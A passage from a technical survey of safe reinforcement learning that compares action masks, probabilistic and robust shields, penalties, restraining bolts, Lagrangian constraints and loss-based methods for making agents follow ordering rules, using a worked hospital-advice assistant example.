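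Varricchione and colleagues assume that at least one action is always permitted. A mask that blocks only immediate violations can leave no permitted action, as in the deadline example. The masked probabilities are then undefined because the formula divides by zero, and the software has to stop, hand control to a person or break the rule.

If the rule is wrong, the theorem still holds, but its guarantee applies to the wrong policies. If the mask lets one patient's check unlock advice for another, the agent can learn the best policy that includes this mistake. If the mask forbids too much, it may exclude the best safe policy. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues note in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that the agent cannot explore properly when the mask can certify only one or a few safe actions. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* addresses this risk with a definition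 of approximate optimality that requires a permitted counterpart for every policy that meets the specification. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves a related optimality result for rules that tolerate a small chance of violation. The next section covers such rules.

Finally, the algorithm has to find the policy. Goodall and Belardinelli prove that Q-learning with a separate stored value for every state and action converges to the best values under the restrictions. Their conditions include a discount factor below 1, rewards that are bounded and never negative, and a learning rate that shrinks at a suitable speed. They give every blocked action a value of 0, which could exceed the value of every permitted action if rewards were negative. The assistant example falls outside the theorem because checking has a reward of −0.1, but checking first is still worth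 about 0.9, which is higher than the 0 for blocked advice.

A programmer can also mask the agent's choices but forget to mask the Q-learning update, which uses the highest estimate in the next situation. Suppose the assistant can wait, and its estimate for unchecked advice starts at 5. The mask blocks unchecked advice, so that estimate stays at 5. Waiting leads back to the same situation, so without discounting the estimate for waiting climbs towards 5, and the assistant waits forever. Krasowski and colleagues avoid this by taking the highest estimate among permitted actions only.

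Neural networks have no comparable guarantee of reaching the best policy. In *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Huang and Ontañón (2020) prove a weaker result, that the update is a correct policy gradient if the learner uses the masked probabilities to compute it. This means the update points in the direction that improves the masked policy.

Suppose an untrained assistant gives its three actions equal scores and the mask removes "advise". When checking turns out well, the correct update raises the score for "check", lowers the score for "end" and leaves "advise" unchanged. An update that uses the unmasked probabilities also lowers the score for "advise". Because weights are shared, that could make the assistant less likely to advise after a check too. In Huang and Ontañón's tests on a small strategy game, the incorrect update earned as much reward as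 the correct one, or more, on most maps, but its policy changed far more sharply between updates. On the largest map, it needed 49% of the training time to solve the task, while the correct update needed 18%.

### Masks compared with penalties

Much of the evidence for masking comes from games, where an invalid action is one the rules forbid, such as commanding a unit that does not exist. Such an action earns nothing, so the agent loses no reward when a mask removes it. The experiments therefore measure how much a mask helps an agent learn, without the conflict between reward and safety that the advice rule creates.

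In theory, a large enough penalty has the same effect as a mask. *VAM* notes that as the penalty for a forbidden action grows without limit, the best policy gives that action zero probability. In training, the two differ greatly. Huang and Ontañón trained agents to harvest resources on maps of four sizes. They compared a mask that removed most invalid choices with penalties of 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 for invalid actions. The table shows average returns over four runs, where a return of 40 counts as solving the task.

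| Map | Best of the four penalties | Mask | Mask removed after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 40 | 40 | 33.5 |
| 10×10 | 0.5 | 40 | 25.9 |
| 16×16 | 1 | 40 | 17.3 |
| 24×24 | 0.5 | 40 | 17.4 |

A random choice of unit was valid 12.5% of the time on the smallest map and only 0.35% of the time on the largest. On the larger maps, agents penalized for invalid actions learned to avoid them but hardly ever harvested anything. Agents given the largest penalty earned 0 even on the smallest map.

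Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy (2026), in *Confessions of a Masked MDP*, argue that penalties waste information. An action's validity is fixed, so one attempt can reveal it, but a penalty mixes it into a noisy reward that the learner has to average over many attempts. They also point out that if the designer already knows the mask, the remaining problem is statistically the same as ordinary reinforcement learning.

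Their own work concerns masks that the agent has to discover. In their model, each attempt reveals a numerical score that determines whether the action is valid, and an invalid action ends all further reward in the episode. A sensible agent makes at most d mistakes, where d is the number of independent features that determine validity. In the worst case, no algorithm can do much better. These mistakes may be acceptable when an invalid action is merely useless, but when the mask represents a safety rule, each mistake is a violation.

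Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, explain why agents without a mask can do badly even with no explicit penalty. If an action is useless in every situation the agent sees early on, training makes that action less likely. Because the weights are shared, the action also becomes less likely in situations where the agent will need it, just as penalties on unchecked advice can discourage checked advice. For a simplified network with n actions, they prove that the action's probability in a situation the agent has not yet reached is at most `exp(−K)/n`, where K is the total suppression from all updates so far.

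They measured this in Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions, where an agent can descend only at a staircase. Without a mask, the probability of descending while standing at a staircase fell from about 2.3% to below 0.01% within 50 million steps, and it stayed below 1% for more than 100 million steps. With a mask, the probability was between about 50% and 100%.

The unmasked agents eventually recovered. With three types of network, the masked agents' final returns were 4–13% higher in Craftax and between 2% lower and 3% higher in a simpler version of the game. For agents with enough training time, a mask may mainly speed up learning.

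Agents trained with a mask also came to depend on it. When Zabounidis and colleagues removed the mask, returns in Craftax fell to −0.9 from between 30 and 46, a much worse drop than in Huang and Ontañón's game. They then also trained the network to predict which actions were valid, and used its predictions in place of the true mask. The best network earned 43.2 this way, compared with 48.8 under the true mask. The predictions were 99% accurate, which is good enough for a game but does not guarantee safety. An ordering constraint rarely needs such a predictor, because keeping the monitor running takes almost no computation.

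Other ways of blocking can earn more reward than masking. Krasowski and colleagues compared masking with two kinds of post-shield on a simulated quadrotor, a small drone with four propellers, using five learning algorithms and ten runs of each. One post-shield replaced an unsafe action with a random safe one, and the other with the closest safe one. All three methods were safe, but random replacement earned the highest reward on average. For continuous actions, the mask had to fit the safe actions into a box centred on the full range, which can exclude some safe actions. This may have put masking at a disadvantage that it would not have with a short list of actions.

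The same experiments compared ways of assigning credit when the shield replaces an action. Penalizing each blocked proposal gave the best results with both post-shields. Crediting the executed action, which Könighofer and colleagues recommend, lowered performance when the replacement was random and helped only when the shield chose the closest safe action.

### Removing actions that cannot be optimal

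A designer who knows that some safe actions are useless can block those as well. *Safety Through Permissibility* (Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu, 2024) calls an action non-permissible if it can never lead to the best return. Its shield blocks both unsafe and non-permissible actions, so the agent has less to explore.

They combine the two by assuming that every unsafe action earns the lowest possible reward and ends the episode. Under this assumption, an unsafe action cannot be optimal, so blocking it does not reduce the best achievable performance. The advice rule violates the assumption because unchecked advice earns 1, the highest reward available. Their argument would apply only if the designer changed that reward.

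In CartPole, a standard task in which an agent balances a pole on a cart, a shield blocked pushes that would make an already tipping pole tip further. The shielded agent solved the task within 200 episodes, while an unshielded one had not solved it after 500. In a driving simulator, the shield blocked steering towards the edge of the road once the car was more than halfway there, and the agent succeeded after 40 episodes. The gain was smaller in the video game Flappy Bird, where the shielded agent needed 1,550 episodes and the unshielded one 1,750, but this still saved more than 20 hours of computing.

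Agents trained with a shield computed in advance from a temporal-logic rule ended up with worse policies in all three tasks. Politowicz and colleagues attribute this partly to crediting the agent's proposed action instead of the executed one. Krasowski and colleagues kept the shield the same and varied only which action was credited, and they found the opposite when blocked actions were replaced at random. The rules also differed in what they covered. In CartPole, the rule covered only the pole's angle, although the agent could also fail by moving the cart too far.

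With the extra blocking, the shield is no longer minimally interfering in the sense used earlier, because it removes actions that break no rule. The designer must also be right about what is optimal, not just what is safe. Politowicz and colleagues limit their analysis to deterministic environments, where this is easier to judge. For the assistant, a second check carries a penalty of 0.1 and achieves nothing if the record stays the same after the first. But if the record can change, the second check may be the only way to give advice, and blocking it would remove the best compliant policy.

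## What if a check can fail or the environment is uncertain?

A check that sometimes fails can change the order of steps an agent has to follow. Suppose every patient has some danger, such as an allergy, and a check of the record misses it 2% of the time. Advice given after a miss harms the patient, and the hospital wants fewer than 1% of patients to be harmed this way.

One check is too few, since it leaves a 2% risk. Two independent checks both miss the danger with probability 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%, which is well within the limit. The ordering constraint therefore has to require two checks:

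`always (advise implies once (check and previously once check))`

Here `previously p` means p held at the previous step. The monitor needs one more state, "checked once", and the best compliant return falls from 0.9 to 0.8.

The checks may not be independent, though. Suppose 1% of dangers were never recorded, and the other misses come from misreading the record. A second check catches nearly all the misreadings but none of the unrecorded dangers, so the risk falls only to 1.01%. More checks of the same record can't bring it below 1%. To do that, the hospital would have to require a different kind of check, such as asking the patient.

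Any number of checks could all miss the danger, so a shield that guards against the worst case would block advice forever. Probabilistic shields, like those with a risk limit in the Snake and drone experiments, instead allow a small probability of violation.

### Risk per step and risk per episode

Even if the risk at each step is limited, the risk of a violation accumulates over an episode. An agent that takes a 1% risk at each of 100 steps has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ chance of at least one violation, or about 63%. To keep the total risk at 1%, each step can carry a risk of only about 0.01%.

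If an assistant sees 100 patients in one episode and the hospital wants less than a 1% chance that any of them comes to harm, two checks per patient are too few, because the total risk is 3.9%. Three checks per patient reduce it to 0.08%.

Some shields limit the risk over a fixed number of future steps, which fails if the danger lies further ahead. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* tests this with an agent that chooses between two roads and then follows its choice for 100 steps. One road is safe, and the other is riskier but gives more reward. The shield had a 5% risk limit. When the limit covered 75 or fewer steps, the agent took the risky road and 40.1% of episodes were unsafe, the same as with no shield. When it covered 100 steps, the agent took the safe road and no episodes were unsafe, but its reward fell from 9.57 to 5.12.

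In another task, the agent earned rewards by visiting checkpoints near a gravity well that could drag it in. Extending the lookahead from 6 steps to 200 cut unsafe episodes from 47.1% to 1.5%, but also cut the reward from 24.61 to 1.24.

### Carrying a risk budget

*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* limits the risk of the whole episode by giving the agent a risk budget that it carries from step to step. The budget q is the highest probability of a violation still allowed from the current state. When the agent acts, it also assigns a budget q′ to each state s′ that might come next. The shield accepts the choice if

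`sum over s′ of P(s′) × q′(s′) ≤ q`, and `q′(s′) ≥ β(s′)` for every s′

where P(s′) is the probability of reaching s′, and β(s′) is the lowest risk that any policy could achieve from there. The average budget can therefore never grow, and the agent can't promise a future risk so low that no policy could deliver it.

Suppose a check also reveals whether the record is complete. Complete records make up 80% of the total, and checking one misses 0.5% of dangers. Checking an incomplete record misses 8%, so the overall miss rate is still 2%. With a starting budget of 1%, the assistant can assign 0.5% to the complete case and 3% to the incomplete one, because 0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 3% = 1%. If the record is complete, the assistant can advise at once. If it is incomplete, advising at once would exceed the 3% budget, but a second independent check cuts the risk to 0.64%. The assistant makes 1.2 checks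 on average and earns 0.88, compared with 0.8 if it always checks twice.

The budget also allows the assistant to choose at random. If records carried no sign of being complete, the assistant could advise after one check in 48% of episodes and after two in the rest. Its overall harm rate would be 0.98%, within the limit, and its return would be 0.85. But nearly half the patients would face a 2% risk. A hospital that objects to this should limit the risk at the moment of advice as well as the average risk.

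This shield keeps the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state within the limit during and after training. It also still allows the best policy within that limit, or a nearly optimal one if β is an approximation. Both guarantees assume that the designer knows the probability of every transition that affects safety, but not the rewards. The proofs cover avoiding unsafe states, and adding a monitor to the state extends them to safety formulas such as the advice rule.

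The experiments set limits between 0.1% and 5%, and the shielded agents stayed within them throughout training. They also earned far more reward than agents trained with two standard constrained-learning methods. They learned slightly more slowly than unshielded agents in most tasks, and much more slowly in a grid where the goal lay beyond lava, because they had to find a bridge or a long detour while unshielded agents quickly learned to head straight for the goal.

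### Why the agent has to declare its plan

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) proved in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that no shield given only the history and the proposed action can both guarantee a probability limit and allow every policy that meets it.

To see why, suppose that half the patients are adults and half are children, that unchecked advice always causes harm, and that the limit is 50%. One policy skips the check only for adults, and another skips it only for children. Both meet the limit, but a policy that skips the check for everyone does not. When the assistant proposes unchecked advice to an adult, the shield can't determine what the assistant would have done with a child. Blocking the advice interferes with the policy that skips the check only for adults. If the shield allows the advice, it must block unchecked advice for children, which interferes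 with the other policy.

The carried budget avoids this problem because the agent divides the budget before it knows which patient will arrive. It can assign 100% to adults and 0% to children, or the reverse, and the shield then enforces that division.

Heck and colleagues instead designed an online shield that starts by permitting only the safest actions. After each episode, it adds choices that it had blocked, provided that the whole set of permitted choices still meets the limit. It has to wait until the episode ends because updating partway through can let unsafe policies through. The order also matters, since permitting a useless risk early can prevent the shield from permitting a useful one later.

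They compared it with a shield that allows no avoidable risk and with an older kind that compares each action's risk with that of the safest available action. The table shows results for agents that pursued reward without regard to safety. Each cell gives the probability of reaching a bad state, followed by the share of the agent's actions that the shield allowed.

| Task and limit | No shield | Older shield | No avoidable risk | Online shield |
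|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power management, 1% | 47.9% | 47.9% (100%) | 0% (77%) | 1.0% (79%) |
| Drone delivery, 20% | 24.0% | 24.0% (100%) | 0% (21%) | 16.0% (54%) |
| Corridor with a pit, 20% | 12.5% | 12.5% (74%) | 0% (2%) | 12.5% (94%) |

The older shield exceeded the limit in two of these tasks because it never blocked anything. In the corridor, the agent stayed within the limit without a shield, yet the shield that allowed no avoidable risk blocked 98% of its actions. The online shield needs a full model of the environment. The experiments measured how much each shield interfered with a trained agent but did not measure its effect on learning.

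### Probabilities inside rules

A single limit on harm can miss differences that matter. Suppose two assistants each harm 6% of their patients. One takes a 6% risk with every patient, while the other puts 12% of patients in a situation with a 50% chance of harm and keeps the rest safe. A hospital may prefer the first, because the second regularly loses control of a case.

Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, in *SC2* (2026), developed a shield for rules that can make this distinction. It uses CPCTL, a restricted probabilistic logic in which one probability requirement can appear inside another. Their experiments use rules of the form

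`P≥0.9 (always P≥0.6 (always not unsafe))`

This requires a probability of at least 90% that the agent never enters a state from which its chance of staying safe forever is below 60%. The first assistant complies because it enters such a state only in the 6% of cases that end in harm. The second doesn't comply because it does so in 12% of cases, more than the 10% allowed. The researchers describe these as states where a person might need to take over.

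SC2 keeps a separate number for each probability requirement in the formula, while the earlier shield keeps a single budget. If the agent proposes something the rule forbids, the software mixes in a safe choice until the result is permitted. As with the earlier shield, every permitted policy complies, including during training, and the best compliant policy remains available. The designer must again know the transition probabilities.

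CPCTL includes a version of weak until in which the first condition must still hold when the second becomes true. This makes no difference to the advice rule, since the assistant can't check and advise in the same step. The logic can therefore express ordering constraints, but the experiments tested only nested avoidance, in a data-streaming task and three grid worlds. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues reported the agents' rewards and relied on the proof to establish safety. The results show that SC2 runs on models with more than 100,000 states. They don't show how much reward it gains over other methods, because the experiments didn't compare them.

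### When the probabilities have to be learned

A hospital would have to estimate the 2% miss rate from tests. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses test data to calculate a range of plausible values for each probability, then builds a shield that meets the limit for every value in the range. The table uses the paper's formula for these ranges, with 95% confidence, independent checks and the 1% limit on harm.

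| Tests | Misses | Plausible miss rate | Checks required | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0–31% | 4 | 0.6 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.05–10.7% | 3 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.2–7.0% | 2 | 0.8 |

So more data shortens the sequence the assistant must follow. A shield that used the observed miss rate would do worst in the first row, where ten tests produced no misses. It would treat the check as perfect and permit advice after running it once, at a true risk of 2%.

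The experiments, which used between 10 and 20,000 samples of every action in every state, showed the same pattern. Shields based on observed rates often broke the limit when data were scarce, although their agents earned high rewards. The robust shields met the limit but earned less until they had enough data. With too little data, the ranges in one version of Pac-Man were so wide that no shield could meet the limit. The researchers measured safety over only 15 episodes at a time, too few to detect small differences in risk, so the case for the robust shields rests mainly on the proof.

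That proof guarantees the limit with a chosen confidence, which was 95% in the experiments. It also requires the designer to either know which transitions are possible or assume a minimum probability for each possible transition. Testing alone is not enough, because a record system that has never returned the wrong patient's file in testing could still do so later.

Robust shielding collects its data from a simulator before training starts. The adaptive shield from the two-roads example instead learns during training. It is given the possible transitions, estimates their probabilities from the agent's experience, and is recomputed every 1,000 episodes. However, a cautious shield blocks actions it has little data on as well as actions known to be dangerous. If the agent never tries the actions with little data, the shield never gets the data that would show they are safe.

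To escape the trap, the researchers let the agent ignore the shield on the 5% of steps where it explored at random. When they restricted these random actions to ones the shield permitted, agents in two of the five environments missed better routes. Because the agent can ignore the shield, safety isn't guaranteed during training, so an assistant should learn this way only with simulated patients. The shield gave no firm guarantee after training either: in an aircraft task, 8.3% of episodes under the final policy were unsafe, despite the 5% limit. When no action meets the limit, this shield permits any action whose risk is close to that of the safest one.

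Caution greatly reduced reward in the gravity task. Over 100 runs, an agent with the adaptive shield earned an average reward of 8.27, while one whose shield knew the true probabilities earned 19.86. Their final policies were about equally safe, with 3.9% and 4.5% of episodes unsafe, respectively, so the difference came from having to learn the probabilities. An unshielded agent earned 30.35, but 99.2% of its episodes were unsafe.

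Recomputing the shield more often had mixed effects on reward. In the gravity task, updating it every 250 episodes instead of every 2,000 cut unsafe episodes from 8.2% to zero but lowered the reward from 12.92 to −2.32. Frequent updates may have committed the agent to a route before it had explored much. In another task, with several goals and terrain with hidden risks, the same change raised the reward from 57.93 to 78.71.

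*ProSh* (2025) combines a risk budget with a learned estimate of future risk, so it needs no model of the environment. Its guarantee depends on the accuracy of that estimate, which is likely to be lowest early in training. The theory covers only deterministic environments.

### Judging several steps at once

A shield can also evaluate a whole sequence of actions, called an option, before the agent begins it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) trains a critic to estimate the probability that an option will finish without a violation. The critic multiplies the safety probabilities of the individual steps and averages over the ways the option might unfold. It learns this from experience, without needing the environment's transition probabilities. The shield multiplies the agent's probability of choosing each option by its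 estimated safety probability, then rescales the results to sum to 1.

This adjustment makes dangerous options less likely but does not set a limit on risk. Suppose the assistant is equally likely to choose "check, advise", which is 98% safe, and "check, check, advise", which is 99.96% safe. After the adjustment, it still chooses the single check 49.5% of the time, and its overall risk falls only from 1.02% to 1.01%. The adjustment works much better when some options are almost certain to cause harm.

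In the experiments, an agent drove around a simulated city, and each option took it to the next intersection. On one map, the car sometimes repeated its last move instead of following a new command, so braking near pedestrians could fail. The option shield reduced violations by 75% compared with a shield that evaluated one step at a time when the critic learned during training, and by 98% when the researchers trained the critic beforehand.

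On a larger map, agents with the option shield learned to reach the goal, but agents with the one-step shield never did. The options probably explain this difference, rather than the shielding, since unshielded agents with the same options also succeeded. The option shield reduced violations by 87% compared with those unshielded agents, even when the critic started untrained.

Ascari and colleagues supplied the options in advance. A designer could do the same for an ordering constraint by supplying "check, check, advise" as a single option, but the agent would then have no order to learn.

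### When the agent cannot tell which state it is in

Sometimes the assistant can't tell whether its check has worked. If two patients share a name, for example, it may have opened the wrong file. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) uses a shield that tracks every state the agent might be in. After each action, the shield works out which states could have followed and discards those that conflict with the new observation. It permits only actions that are safe in all the remaining states. With this shield, the assistant would have to wait until something, such as a date of birth, ruled out the wrong file.

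This shield requires only the possible transitions and observations, not their probabilities. It guarantees that the agent never reaches an unsafe state or a dead end. But like other worst-case shields, it would never permit advice if every check might have missed the danger.

A shield that tracked probabilities could do better. Suppose half the patients have a danger and checks never raise false alarms. After one clear check, the chance that the patient has a danger is

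`(0.5 × 0.02) / (0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5) = 1.96%`

After a second clear check it is 0.04%, and advice would be within the limit.

Tracking sets of states already takes a lot of computation, since 64 states form about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible sets. Carr and colleagues reduce this number by splitting the environment into parts and computing a shield for each. Four parts of 16 states have only 262,140 sets between them, not counting the neighbouring states that each part must include so that the agent can cross between parts safely. They report that this method handles environments two orders of magnitude larger than earlier model-based methods could.

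### Do these results carry over to ordering constraints?

None of these studies reports a test in which one action must come before another. Almost all the tasks involve avoiding places or objects, such as lava, bombs, ghosts and pedestrians, and some also require the agent to reach a goal. The closest to an ordering constraint is the rule in the data-streaming task used with the risk-budget shield, which lets the agent select fast transmission at most 20 times in 40 steps. This rule depends on the agent's past actions, but only on how many times it has selected fast transmission.

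The safety guarantees still apply to the advice rule wherever their assumptions hold, because a monitor turns a forbidden order of steps into an unsafe state. The results on learning speed are less likely to apply, because a shielded assistant must still discover the required steps, and unreliable checks add more of them.

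## Can an agent learn the order from rewards?

Agents have learned ordering constraints from rewards in several experiments, in both small simulations and language models. Training alone never guarantees compliance, because the forbidden action stays available and the agent will take it if it has learned to rate that action highest. The methods differ mainly in how they turn the rule into something the agent can learn from.

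### Restraining bolts

De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2019), in *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, borrowed the name from a *Star Wars* device that limits what a droid can do. Their bolt is a program that runs alongside the agent and tracks one or more temporal-logic formulas with monitors. At every step it gives the agent the monitors' current states and some extra reward, but it blocks nothing. The agent's total reward for a step is

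`R(s, a, s′) + sum of r_i over every formula i whose monitor accepts`

where R is the agent's ordinary reward and r_i is the reward attached to formula i.

The bolt can use information that the agent lacks, such as the ages of guests at a party. De Giacomo and colleagues prove that the agent needs only its own observations and the monitors' states to learn the best policy for the combined reward. The proof assumes that the bolt's hidden information does not help predict what happens next.

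For the advice assistant, much depends on which formula earns the bonus. Suppose the bolt pays 1 at the end of the episode.

| Episode | No bonus | Bonus for `(not advise) W check` | Bonus for a check followed by advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| advise | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| check, advise | 0.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| end | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| check, end | −0.1 | 0.9 | −0.1 |

A bonus of 1 for satisfying the weak-until rule has the same effect as a penalty of 1 for violating it, with 1 added to every return. A larger bonus can therefore create the early-training trap described above. A bonus for completing the sequence cannot create this trap, because unchecked advice always earns more than ending, however large the bonus. But it does encourage advice that the record rules out, as a penalty for doing nothing does.

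The timing of the bonus also matters. If the bolt gave a reward of 1 after every step at which the weak-until rule held, each check would bring a net reward of 0.9, and the assistant could keep checking forever. De Giacomo and colleagues let a formula refer to the end of the episode, so that the bolt gives the bonus only once.

Two of their experiments involve order. In the video game *Breakout*, the agent had to clear columns of bricks from left to right. An agent that could both move its paddle and shoot learned this within five minutes of training, while one that could only move was given a smaller wall and an hour to train. In the other experiment, a robot on a 5×7 grid had to visit cells of seven colours in a fixed colour order. One robot learned a 14-visit version within three minutes, and another, which had to turn before changing direction, learned a 21-visit version within an hour.

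Random exploration would almost never complete 21 visits in the right order, so the bolt gives part of the reward early, as the monitor advances. This technique is called reward shaping. In the earlier example with ten actions and three required steps, rewarding just the first step gives the agent something to learn from in one random try in ten, instead of one in 1,000.

In both experiments, the agent gave up little or no reward by following the order. The robot had no other task to complete, and the *Breakout* agent earned its ordinary reward for bricks in any column. But the advice assistant earns more by breaking its rule. In Varricchione and colleagues' cocktail-party experiment, where the rule excluded some rewarded deliveries, the agent with a restraining bolt still broke the rule during training. De Giacomo and colleagues chose training times long enough that a compliant policy always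 emerged, so their results don't show how often learning fails. They state that they don't guarantee compliance during or after training.

### A penalty that adjusts itself

The designer of a bolt has to choose the size of the bonus. An alternative is to set a limit on violations and let the training process find the price. The agent then maximises its expected reward J_R subject to J_C ≤ d, where J_C is the expected cost of violations and d is the limit. In practice, it maximises

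`J_R − λ × (J_C − d)`

where λ, called the Lagrange multiplier, acts as the penalty.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, combine this idea with temporal logic. Their method, PPO-LTL, builds on proximal policy optimization (PPO), a popular algorithm that limits how far the policy can move in one update. It works in four steps:

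1. Software translates each rule into an automaton, which runs as a monitor. The policy receives the monitor's state as an input.
2. When the monitor detects a violation, it outputs a cost, weighted by the importance of the rule. A requirement to reach a goal eventually adds a cost at every step until the agent gets there.
3. The learner estimates how much better or worse than average each action is for reward (A_r) and for cost (A_c). It then updates the policy using A_r − λA_c.
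4. After the update, λ changes according to how far the cost is from the limit:

`λ ← max(0, λ + α × (J_C − d))`

Here α sets how fast the penalty changes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes separate critics for reward and cost as the usual arrangement. Neither critic's predictions then have to change just because λ has changed, which avoids a difficulty with rising penalties mentioned earlier.

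Suppose the hospital allows unchecked advice in 1% of episodes, α is 0.05, and the assistant fully adapts to each new value of λ. It starts at λ = 0 and always skips the check, so λ rises by 0.05 × 0.99 = 0.0495 per round. After three rounds λ is 0.1485, which exceeds the 0.1 reward the assistant loses by checking, so it switches to checking first. Violations stop, and λ falls by only 0.0005 per round. After 98 rounds it drops below 0.1, the assistant skips the check for every patient for one round, and the cycle repeats.

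The long-run violation rate is about the requested 1%, but the violations come in bursts. Real policies change more gradually, so the swings are milder. Even so, *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes oscillation as intrinsic to traditional methods of this kind.

The same paper points out that a single multiplier limits only the average cost. If 1% of patients were children, the assistant could meet its limit without ever checking a child's record. A network that produces a separate multiplier for each state addresses this, but the paper warns that it can make the oscillations worse.

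A limit of zero would rule out such bargains, but λ could then never fall. If λ rose too high before the assistant learned to check, the assistant would stop advising and λ would stay high. A small positive limit at least lets λ fall again.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, on average, training approaches a region where small changes to the policy or the multiplier bring little further improvement. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the resulting policy follows the rules. They tested the method in CARLA, a driving simulator, running each version three times.

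| Method | Collision rate | Share of route completed |
|---|---|---|
| PPO without constraints | 0.262 | 1.3% |
| PPO with a shield | 0.267 | 7.2% |
| PPO-LTL, strict limit (0.02) | 0.143 | 7.7% |
| PPO-LTL, looser limit (0.1) | 0.170 | 23.6% |
| Collision rule only, loose limit | 0.193 | 26.9% |

The strict version cut the collision rate by 45% compared with plain PPO, but the runs varied widely, with the strict version's rate at 0.143 ± 0.110. A limit of 0.05, between the two limits in the table, gave a higher collision rate than either, at 0.273. The version with only a collision limit and no temporal rules completed the largest share of its route on average, so it is unclear how much the temporal rules contributed. The comparison with shielding is also weak, because a sound shield against collisions would have prevented them.

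The second environment, ZonesEnv, comes closer to an ordering constraint, since its rules include avoiding blue zones until the robot has reached a green one. However, the results table gives only the robot's reward and how often it hit a wall. The two versions of PPO-LTL hit walls at rates of 4.3% and 4.7%, compared with 3.7% for plain PPO, and earned about the same reward. Zhang and colleagues report a large violation cost for a standard constrained method without temporal rules but no matching figure for PPO-LTL, so a reader can't tell how well their agents followed the order. PPO-LTL added only 4% to the training time.

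### Ranking safety above reward

A large enough reward can always outweigh a finite penalty for breaking a safety rule. Bozkurt, Wang and Pajic (2021), in *Model-Free Learning of Safe yet Effective Controllers*, rank the objectives instead. Their algorithm first maximises the probability of obeying the rule, then the probability of completing the task, and only then the reward.

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes a simpler design by Neufeld that keeps two values for each action, one for expected reward and one for expected violations. Before a check, the assistant's violation value is −1 for "advise" and 0 for both "check" and "end". The assistant discards "advise" because its violation value is lower, then picks "check" because that leads to a return of 0.9, while ending earns 0. The designer doesn't have to choose a penalty, and the extra 0.1 from skipping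 the check doesn't affect the decision.

Bozkurt and colleagues warn against merging the safety rule and the task into one formula. Suppose the formula requires the assistant to check the record and then eventually give advice, but the record system is down. Ending the episode and giving unchecked advice both break the formula, so the assistant chooses the option with the higher reward, which is giving unchecked advice. If the safety rule is separate and ranks above the task, the assistant ends the episode instead.

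Strict ranking can make an agent too cautious. If a check misses 2% of dangers and the top-ranked objective is to avoid harm, ending is always safer than advising, so the assistant would never advise. A risk limit like those in the previous section would let it advise. The method from Bozkurt and colleagues also needs no model of the environment, so the agent has to discover what is unsafe by doing it.

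### Adding the rule to a sequence model's loss

An agent can avoid new violations during training by learning only from recorded episodes, an approach called offline reinforcement learning. *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Ansarifard, Mancanelli and colleagues, 2026) uses two kinds of offline model, the Decision Transformer and the Trajectory Transformer. Both treat an episode as a sequence and learn to predict what comes next, much as a language model does with text.

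Training normally minimises a loss that measures how badly the model predicts the recorded data. The researchers add a second loss for the rule:

`L = α × L_rule + (1 − α) × L_data`, with `L_rule = −log(P)`

Here α is the weight on the rule, and P is the estimated probability that an episode generated by the model satisfies the formula. The method estimates P by generating episodes and running them through the rule's automaton. It uses soft samples, which put most of their weight on one action but leave some on the others, because ordinary sampling picks a single action each time and so provides no gradient for learning. The automaton therefore tracks a probability for each of its states.

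Suppose the assistant's first action is 70% advise, 20% check and 10% end. The monitor then has probability 0.7 of being in "violated", 0.2 in "checked" and 0.1 in "unchecked". No violation can follow a check or the end of the episode, so P is 0.3 and the rule loss is 1.20. If the model shifts ten percentage points from "advise" to "check", the loss falls to 0.92. Shifting them to "end" lowers it by the same amount. The rule loss therefore does not distinguish real compliance from vacuous compliance, and any preference for checking has to come from the recorded data.

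In Ansarifard and colleagues' grid-world experiments with bombs and goals, a Decision Transformer trained only on the data hit a bomb in every episode. Rule weights up to 0.4 made no difference. At 0.6 the agent avoided every bomb but never reached a goal, and at 0.8 it avoided every bomb and always reached a goal. The pattern was the same when the formula also required the agent to reach a goal, so at 0.6 the agent still failed to complete its task despite an explicit liveness requirement.

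The Trajectory Transformer improved much less. With the best weight, the share of episodes that satisfied the bomb rule rose from 35.3% to 49.9%. When the formula also required reaching a goal, the share rose from 1.8% to 4.7%. The researchers have not yet explained the difference between the models. Their method accepts ordering formulas, and they suggest testing this by having the agent visit coloured cells in a set order, but they did not run such a test.

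### A compliance score for language models

For language models that call tools, Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, turn a whole procedure into a single score. The procedure is a set of temporal-logic constraints, each with a weight, and the score is

`C = 1 − (weight of violated constraints) / (weight of all constraints)`

The constraint on the overall sequence of calls has a weight of 4. Constraints on the order of two particular calls, or on the number of calls, have a weight of 3 each. Taking the right branch has a weight of 2, using the arguments given in the prompt 1.5, and getting every argument exactly right, including computed ones, 1. Unlike the rule of the same name from Kamath and colleagues, the language's Before rule fails if either call is missing, so a model that makes no calls earns no reward for their order.

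Elkoussy and Perez used the score to fine-tune Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The reward for each attempt was

`0.5 × C + 0.25 × A + 0.25 × exp(−d)`

A is 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format, and 0 otherwise. The distance d measures how far the model's tool calls are from a reference sequence. Each missing, extra or wrong tool adds 1, and the right tool with the wrong arguments adds 0.5.

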